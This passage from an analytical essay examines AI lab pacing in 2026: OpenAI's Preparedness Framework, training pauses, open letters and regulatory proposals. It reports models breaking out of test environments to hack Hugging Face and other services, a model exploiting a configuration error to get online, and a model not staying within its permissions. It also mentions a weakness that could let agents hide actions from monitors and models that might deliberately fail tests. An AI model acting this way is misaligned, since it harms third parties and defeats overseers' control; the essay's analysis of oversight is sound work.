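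The argument also leaves out that withdrawing a promise weakens trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms need that trust to stop together. Now that Anthropic has dropped its pledge, rivals and governments have less reason to rely on the next one, whether it comes from Anthropic or anyone else.

### OpenAI's right to adjust to a careless rival

OpenAI had dealt with the same problem ten months earlier by writing competition into its rules. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities the company regards as dangerous and what safeguards they need. In the revision of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions. OpenAI would have to:

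- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had actually changed;
- acknowledge publicly that it was making an adjustment;
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, which in context means more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew immediate criticism. Suppose two careful companies have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a third releases a dangerous system with safeguards rated 3. If both careful companies had such a clause, they could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third. If a fourth company then released a system with safeguards rated 1, they could drop to 2. The most careless developer would set the standard for everybody, and Anthropic later said the same would happen if it paused alone.

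The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this slide, but whether it can depends on the kind of harm. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from the rival's model, a second model that gives the same help adds little danger, and OpenAI could honestly say so. That reasoning fails for accidents, because a model that escapes from its developer's computers does new damage however careless competitors have been. OpenAI's problems in 2026 were of this kind.

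Confirming that a rival's safeguards are weaker is also hard. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The statement came in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published with the company on 30 November 2026. A company can test a rival's released product, but it can't confirm much about what happens inside the rival's laboratory.

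OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the company was rewriting the whole framework, so the clause may be changed or dropped.

### The pauses of 2026

The Preparedness Framework contributed to the stoppages that followed, but none of the three texts directly caused them. Most of the stoppages affected reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Models in RL often run code and use tools, and they sometimes learn to earn the reward by cheating.

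| Company | What it held back | When | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Resumed with tighter isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Restarted after smaller trial runs |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier RL training | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Mostly resumed by 1 September |
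| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed with no internet access in training |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | From late September | Still held back on 18 November |

The first of these followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

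On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework, and it paused parts of its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model's development specifically because of cyber concerns.

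OpenAI announced the two-week RL pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs continued, and the company used them to check its safeguards before restarting the largest one. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety. Before resuming work, OpenAI required stronger isolation for anything that ran code written by a model, and it widened its monitoring. Automated monitors now examine a model's internal activity and its actions. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the run unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

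OpenAI did not quantify the total burden, describing it only as "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the compute used to run models) that it covers. This extra compute is still needed after the pause ends, and a rival that skips the monitoring avoids it. The delay to Astra itself was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was at the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it two days later, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

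The day after OpenAI's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. If most of those weeks had already passed by then, some of Anthropic's training was on hold when it made the earlier claim.

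Anthropic's incidents happened while its models were being tested without their normal cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that in one case an outside company had misconfigured the test environment and left it open to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Before resuming training, Anthropic built a system that scans a model's actions, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape and alerts a person, according to Fortune (2026). The cost of the pause is not public.

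OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September. A model was being trained in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but it used a configuration error to get online and reach another company's chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and barred its staff from using them with tools. It then set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched the flaws and decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it has better safeguards.

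The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, resuming RL training and internal use of its frontier models. The company made this public only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, a competitor that relied on public statements would have thought OpenAI was still pausing. This delay, twice as long as the pause itself, is a small example of the kind that undermines mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's work.

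On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes and so could not confirm that they were good enough.

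OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November, still listed the model as held back for more time to meet the company's safety standards. Of these cases, this one comes closest to what the earlier promises described, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model. However, OpenAI already had a strong product on sale, which makes waiting easier.

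### Why incidents moved the companies more than promises

In these cases the companies stopped training after incidents of their own, and they softened their advance promises when competition made them inconvenient to keep. The one clear exception came in November 2026, when Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks and Amodei said that no security or safety problem had caused the delay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

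An incident shows a company that a particular kind of danger is real. If the company carries on anyway, it can expect victims, regulators and its own staff to ask why. It also knows what to repair, so a pause would have a foreseeable end. Under Anthropic's old pledge, a pause could have lasted until somebody solved a research problem, while rivals pulled ahead.

The companies also gave up little in these pauses compared with what the promises might have required. OpenAI said that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but gave no figure, and 11 days is not long even in an industry where a lead may last only weeks. In August both companies had some training on hold at about the same time, so neither held back alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead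 for its mission. Investors do not seem to have minded much, since they valued the company at $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November, though the figure later settled at around $1.3 trillion. The record supports the view that a company can withstand a pause of a few weeks, but it provides almost no evidence about whether one would hold back for six months while its rivals carried on.

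Written rules can still be useful. OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold before it had a model that could reach it, and in August it applied its strictest security to Astra on preliminary evidence, more than three weeks before it was sure. A rule that ties a named capability to particular safeguards lets a company comply and keep working, which is probably why OpenAI's rule held up better than Anthropic's pledge to stop altogether.

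The damage occurred where the rules had a gap. Before July, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every test and training run in which models used tools. The company has since said it needs to go beyond the current framework. Engineers normally learn from incidents this way, and it worked tolerably here because the harm was limited and the companies could contain it. But it is a poor plan when the first accident cannot be undone, which is the case the 2018 and 2023 promises were meant for.

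Both companies made new promises in November 2026. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In an essay of 30 November, OpenAI commits to forgo superintelligence if building it would mean that people lose control of their future, and calls on the other frontier developers to accept the same condition, as The Free Press Journal reports. These commitments are larger than the old ones but vaguer. OpenAI's Charter had a two-year trigger and Anthropic's first policy had defined capability levels, while the new statements include no measurement and leave each company to judge when its condition has been met.

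## Researchers' forums and open letters

OpenAI's 2018 promise and Anthropic's 2023 promise each bound only one company. For companies to hold back together, each must believe the others will too. Researchers have argued for years, mostly on a few websites, about how to achieve this. Since 2023 they have also tried open letters.

### Where specialists argue

Much of the debate takes place on three linked websites. Anyone can post on LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The Alignment Forum publishes technical work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) by a smaller group of approved members, and copies it to LessWrong. The Effective Altruism Forum is for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, many of whom consider AI risk the top priority.

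Newsletters such as Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten and the one by Zvi Mowshowitz sort through these arguments for a larger audience. Longer work, including Fudenberg and Koh's race models, tends to appear first as preprints, which no journal has yet reviewed. People also meet in person. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz announced a talk at The Takeoff, a conference in Washington in November 2026.

Forum readers disagree about slowing AI development. A 2023 open letter calling for a pause drew so many negative comments on LessWrong that Esben Kran wrote a defence of it there. He thought even a failed letter would help, because scientists, lobbyists, politicians and journalists could cite it to justify their own work on AI risks.

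Ideas from these sites can become law. In March 2023 Beth Barnes, who led the testing group that became METR, described on LessWrong how her team had checked whether GPT-4 and Claude could gain resources and evade human control. She wanted such tests in place early, so that developers would know when to pause scaling until they had adequate safeguards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September and credited her group with inspiring it. The Seoul promises came in May 2024, and on 29 September 2025 California's governor signed a law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

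The idea took two and a half years to become law, and its most demanding part was dropped. California's law requires a company to follow its own framework, but the company still decides when, if ever, that framework would require it to stop.

### Four statements and who signed them

Open letters aim at people who never read the forums. Four have had wide attention.

| Statement | Demand | Signatures | Signed by the head of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind |
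|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4 | 33,705 (February 2026) | None |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No specific measure | Several hundred | All three |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition until two conditions hold | Over 50,000 (November 2025) | None |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for tools that would make a slowdown possible | 1,324 (2 August 2026) | Anthropic's |

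The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race", asked all of them to pause immediately, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. The letter said the pause should be verifiable but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, did not explain how to verify it. The signature count in the table comes from an archived copy of the letter's page on the Longterm Wiki. No frontier developer announced a pause. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched xAI that July.

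Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it. Signing did not require them to change anything at their companies, because the statement did not mention speed. Politicians still took it seriously. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament that September.

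The statement of 22 October 2025 also came from the Future of Life Institute, and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". One signatory stressed in Asia Times that it called for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. By November the signatories included religious leaders and five Nobel laureates, and the Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) cites polling in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and 5% supported the status quo. No government with a frontier developer in its territory has adopted the ban.

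*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. All its signatories work for AI companies. They say these companies may be close to automating AI research, that society "may need the option to buy time", and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

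*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on the first evening, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Simon Willison noted on his blog that the total was 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text as companies. Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg did not sign.

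Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn company sizes, that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed by that evening. Most employees had had only a few hours to decide, so the low figures are weak evidence of how many disagreed. They do show that the letter had much more support among senior researchers than a count of all staff would suggest.

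The people who could carry out the demands in the four statements signed only when those demands were mild or vague. The chief executives of the leading companies signed neither of the letters that would have stopped work there. Mowshowitz thinks the 2026 letter achieved about as much as it could, because stronger wording would have reduced the number of signatures. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went through it clause by clause and found it far too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it, and its engineers would not begin a statement by praising better commutes. He still called the letter progress.

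### How a letter could change a company's choice

In one game, a company would rather wait together with its rival than release alone. The outcome scores 4 for the company if both wait, 3 if it releases while the rival waits, 2 if both release and 1 if it waits while the rival releases. *p* is the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will wait.

- Waiting is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*.
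- Releasing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*.

Waiting is better for a company when *p*, the chance that the other company also waits, is above one half. A company that puts this chance at 40% releases, even though it would have preferred that both wait. If something raises its estimate to 60%, it waits.

Private assurances may not be enough to persuade companies to delay a release. Company A may learn in confidence that company B would wait if A did, but still worry that B does not know the same about A. In that case, B would expect A to release and would release too. B can have the same worry. Both need common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other would wait, knows that the other knows this, and so on. A public list of names can create this common knowledge at once, because everyone can read it and knows that everyone else can too.

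Several signatories had this in mind. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller American developer, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, went further, saying that coordination becomes possible once people at the laboratories, in China as well as the United States, see that the others also want to slow down. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes Shakeel Hashim, editor of the newsletter Transformer, who thought the letter's main purpose was to show that the American companies might all be willing to stop if the others did.

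The letter's text supports Schulman's modest version better than Klingner's. The signers ask for tools without saying that anyone would use them. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google expected pacing to be very difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. A rival who reads the comments learns that many people at the other companies want the option to slow down, which should raise *p* a little.

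Promises to wait also have a credibility problem. In the scores above, a company that intends to release gets 3 if its rival waits and only 2 if its rival also releases, so it has a reason to announce that it will wait, whatever it plans. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. Signers give up almost nothing and can still release, so a signature does not show who is sincere. Common knowledge can help only in this game, not in the strict prisoner's dilemma.

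A letter can have effects even if rivals do not believe it. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that this one made a slowdown respectable to discuss in Washington, gave think tanks an endorsement to cite, and signalled to employees that their executives would not punish them for favouring a slowdown. A reader of Mowshowitz who sometimes talks to policymakers agreed, writing that politicians know they cannot judge which AI risks matter and that public signals from credible people give them cover to act.

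### Objections to the 2026 letter

According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), the most common complaint was that the signatories wanted the government to stop work they could stop themselves. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, said much the same to Amodei and Altman in September, when they called for a slower pace. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote, "You guys are the frontier," and told them to go ahead and slow down.

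Alexander answers that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10%. Its researchers and computing capacity would move to its competitors, and the most careful company would lose its power to lobby for anything better. This is a good reply to a demand that one company stop alone, but a weaker one to Sacks, who was addressing two companies that he believes hold a duopoly. The two could stop together, but an agreement between competitors about how fast to develop their products may break antitrust law. Sacks regards that concern as a pretext for forming a cartel.

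Even without an agreement, the most senior signatories could have offered more. The AI Daily Brief observes that the co-founders, chief scientists and chief executive among them had the standing to propose a date, draft criteria or a coalition, but proposed none. Schulman himself wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Anthropic and OpenAI took a small step towards this in September by promising to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with continuing, employee-like access.

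Other critics suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules that keep newcomers out. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposes most AI regulation, thought it outrageous that the two leading laboratories wanted the government to promote worldwide limits on their sector. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains that such rules could help established companies because an audit is a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb but a start-up cannot. That column attacks Amodei's September essay, which proposed audits, but the July letter proposes neither audits nor licences.

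A simple limit on the most advanced models would hurt the leading companies, since smaller ones could catch up while it lasted. A costly approval process would help the leaders. The letter does not specify either measure, so the suspicion that it favors the leaders is a reasonable warning about what might come next, but it does not describe well what people signed. Some signatories share the suspicion. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI described his support as conflicted because he opposes regulatory capture and distrusts governments with technology this powerful. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI, and that a mechanism invented in a crisis would probably be a bad one.

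Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts the companies but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure produces a race to the bottom, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. On that view, going to the government was right.

The third charge is naivety about China. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that satellites cannot detect progress in AI, that inspectors could not confirm what companies in an authoritarian country were doing, and that a pacing agreement would therefore slow only the United States. It compares the letter to the Paris climate agreement, under which, in its account, the United States promised immediate cuts while China let its emissions keep rising.

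The signatories could accept most of the premises. They write that each country and company is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools for a joint slowdown. Hashim takes those tools to include treaty drafts, direct talks with China, and technology for checking compliance, such as a way to confirm that a training run stays below an agreed size. If nobody can build reliable checks, Dossier is right about any eventual agreement, but it would still be worthwhile to find out whether they can be built. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, compared the request to preparing for a storm that forecasters give a 50% chance of arriving.

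Preparation needs a willing government on each side, and the critics have a stronger case on this point. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Trump rejected the September appeals and that China's foreign ministry called them fearmongering. In The AI Daily Brief's view, many people in AI imagine a conscientious White House debating technical details, when policy actually depends on a few officials and the president's mood.

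### Was 2023 too early?

Amodei did not sign the pause letter, but he signed the 2026 letter and borrowed its title for his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying them to prevent such behaviour to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

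People in the forums had made a similar argument in 2023. Alexander recalls that some wanted to save a pause for the final stretch, when AI would be good enough to help with alignment research and even a six-month pause would achieve a lot. He believes they have turned out to be right.

The 2023 signatories asked laboratories and independent experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols that outsiders would audit. They also asked developers to work with policymakers on regulators, liability rules and ways of tracking large amounts of compute. None of this requires a model that can deceive anyone. In support of a pause in 2023, the signatories could also cite the 2026 letter, according to which the world still lacks the tools for a joint slowdown. Those tools might have been easier to agree on three years earlier, when fewer companies were near the frontier and much less money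 was at stake.

Alexander agrees with Amodei on the timing of the pause itself but offers another answer to the argument for waiting. Next year's models will always be better for research than this year's, so that argument can always be made, and a slowdown takes a long time to arrange. Amodei is probably right that six months of alignment experiments on GPT-4 would have taught researchers little. His argument does not apply to the slower work of building institutions, which could have begun in 2023 with or without a pause. It is less clear that a six-month halt would have produced those institutions, since governments rarely finish such work that quickly and the letter included no way to renew the pause.

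### Resigning in public

Staff take a personal risk when they threaten to resign. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within days. Another of Mowshowitz's readers contrasted this with *Pacing the Frontier*, which tried to change a government's policy, and said employees' letters work when they press their own management. *Pacing the Frontier* also contained no threat to resign.

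Individual departures have had smaller effects. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company that spring, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he risked losing his shares. After the terms became public, OpenAI released former employees from them, which made it easier for others to speak. That June a group of current and former AI workers published a letter on the subject. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how companies usually respond to such protests by dissolving the team concerned and announcing that its work is now everybody's responsibility.

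Jacob Coxon, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that the industry was "gambling with our lives", and his post drew 165 million views, according to Townhall. Within days, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency for AI. In November, Coxon pledged to donate his Anthropic shares, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

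Townhall's columnist is suspicious of the episode. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for no more than four months, the *Wall Street Journal* published its story 18 minutes before his post, and the first three accounts to spread it belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs an Anthropic investor's giving. These details suggest that somebody planned the publicity. They don't show whether Coxon is right about the danger, though his short time at the company limits how much he could have seen.

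Amodei published his essay four days after the resignation, but his stated reasons for writing it were the acceleration of AI research since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had reached a similar view without leaving. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his judgement that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

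A researcher who resigns loses any say in what the company does next, and the company does not have to slow down if it can replace them. The most senior people rarely leave the race altogether. Leike and Schulman both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, which transferred safety expertise from one competitor to another.

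## Proposals to slow the leading American developers

By the autumn of 2026 many people at Anthropic and OpenAI had said they wanted AI to advance more slowly, but few had specified what a company would have to stop doing. A company could slow down by training fewer models, releasing them later or not using them for AI research. On 18 November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew how pacing would work. He warned that if specialists did not work out good mechanisms soon, policymakers would turn to a flawed one. Within two weeks both companies had published proposals with some of the details.

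### From tests before release to limits on training

Amodei's proposals grew stricter during the year. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed tests for frontier models similar to those for airliners, whose designs the Federal Aviation Administration has to approve before the aircraft carry passengers. For every model trained with more than a set amount of compute, a qualified outside body would assess four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

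In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei proposed three steps towards a slower pace. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it promised to do so.

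The essay of 30 November turned to legislation. Amodei listed five principles for companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarised as follows:

- Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to publish serious incidents.
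- A government agency, or an outside body with government approval, would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could stop its release, its training or its internal use under a defined procedure.
- Developers would have to give independent evaluators access close to that of employees.
- After training a much more capable model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successors. The agency in charge could extend the wait.
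- The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of ability without the safety and security standards for that level.

The largest change since June concerns what happens before release. AI systems, unlike aircraft still being designed, can cause harm at that stage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check at the point of sale would have come too late. Rules on internal use would also make it harder for a company to build a hidden lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden leads are one of the things that make pacing hard to sustain.

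The last principle bases limits on what a model can do rather than on its training compute. Compute is easier to measure, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. Suppose a law capped training at 10^27 FLOP and efficiency doubled every year. After three years the cap would allow a model that would have needed 8 × 10^27 FLOP when the law passed. A capability threshold does not loosen in this way, but applying it depends on tests, and a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it. Compute is still a sensible way to decide which models to test, and Amodei used it for that purpose in June.

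### Examiners inside the company

In Amodei's September plan, a team of embedded evaluators from an organisation such as METR would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to judge whether its models are aligned. The team would examine training methods as well as finished models. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. For example, an evaluator with access to the computing logs could check a company's claim that it had not used a new model for research for two weeks. Embedded evaluators could also check the company's fixes, which METR and Redwood Research had not done when they published their findings about OpenAI's internal systems.

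Amodei reports that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and the September White House accord recommends similar steps to the whole industry.

He cites banking as the precedent, because government supervisors work inside some large banks. Their record is mixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had noticed problems but had not made the bank fix them fast enough. Evaluators invited in by an AI company have even less power, because the company can end the arrangement. They would have more influence if a regulator chose them and could block a model based on their findings, so this principle depends heavily on the one about testing.

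### How much time a waiting period adds

Developers already use their newest models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. Amodei thinks full recursive self-improvement may soon be possible and that no company should attempt it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay, says he compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Without it, a model with aims of its own could sabotage safety research or train the next model to share those aims, and each generation would be harder to examine than the last.

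Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. A wait's effect on progress depends on how much the new model speeds up research, because staff can keep using the old one during the wait. Suppose research goes *k* times as fast with the new model, and the wait lasts *w* days. During the wait, the developer does work that would have taken *w*/*k* days with the new model, so it loses *w* × (1 − 1/*k*) days per generation. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait delays progress by 45 days.

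The table applies this to a developer that would otherwise train four generations in a year, one every three months.

| Speed of research with the new model | Total delay with a 14-day wait | Total delay with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 11 days | 72 days |
| Twice as fast | 28 days | 180 days |
| No progress at all without it | 56 days | 360 days |

At most, the four generations would take just under 14 months with the short wait and almost two years with the long one. A developer that trains two generations a year would lose half as many days over the same year's work.

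The wait would barely slow developers while AI adds little to research, but would slow them more as AI does more of the work. This makes it easier to accept for people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will amount to much.

The calculation probably overstates the delay in some cases. Pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data, can take months, and a company could schedule it to overlap with the wait. The proposed law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer might also avoid the wait by training a series of small upgrades that each fell below the threshold. Legislators could prevent this by counting all the improvement since the last model that completed a wait. They would also have to define when training ends, since developers often keep adjusting a model for months.

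### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to give itself time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) against theft and to improve alignment. According to Mynavi News, smaller research projects continue, and the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January. It has moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run models, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. The most sensitive models now have to run on computing clusters that few people can enter. Freedom Bunker adds that Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

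Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions how much of this is new or can be checked. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. The company had also listed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay as leadership on safety. The 14-day rule exempts safety and security research, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

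The prospectus both hurts and helps Anthropic's case. A company can be sued over a false statement in a prospectus, so Tech Trenches accepts that something really did change. The embedded evaluators could resolve the remaining doubts if Anthropic let them publish the relevant dates and the list of exempt projects.

It is harder to say whether six weeks is a large sacrifice. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the company had released two new models on 9 November, so customers did not have to wait for anything they expected that month. Tech Trenches also cites an earlier and longer case. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. That hold applied to release, though, so Anthropic could still have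 used the model in its research. The transfer of staff may be the most useful of the November measures, because it adds to safety work whether or not anybody else slows down.

### OpenAI's limit on how smart a model may be

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, came out on the same day as Amodei's essay. It proposes limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which developers could relax as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also proposes a series of capability thresholds, and each developer would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing one. Amodei would instead restrict how companies use a new model to build the next one. Altman called OpenAI's proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

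A limit on intelligence requires a way to measure it, and OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other tests. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Lower scores mean better predictions. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

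Pachocki published OpenAI's scores in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. The middle column converts each score into a typical probability, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right token | Abilities at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
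| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 (forecast) | About 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects another large change |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in ability, and Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. This uncertainty is a reason to be careful before reaching the next level, but it also means that a limit of, say, 0.70 would not correspond to any known danger.

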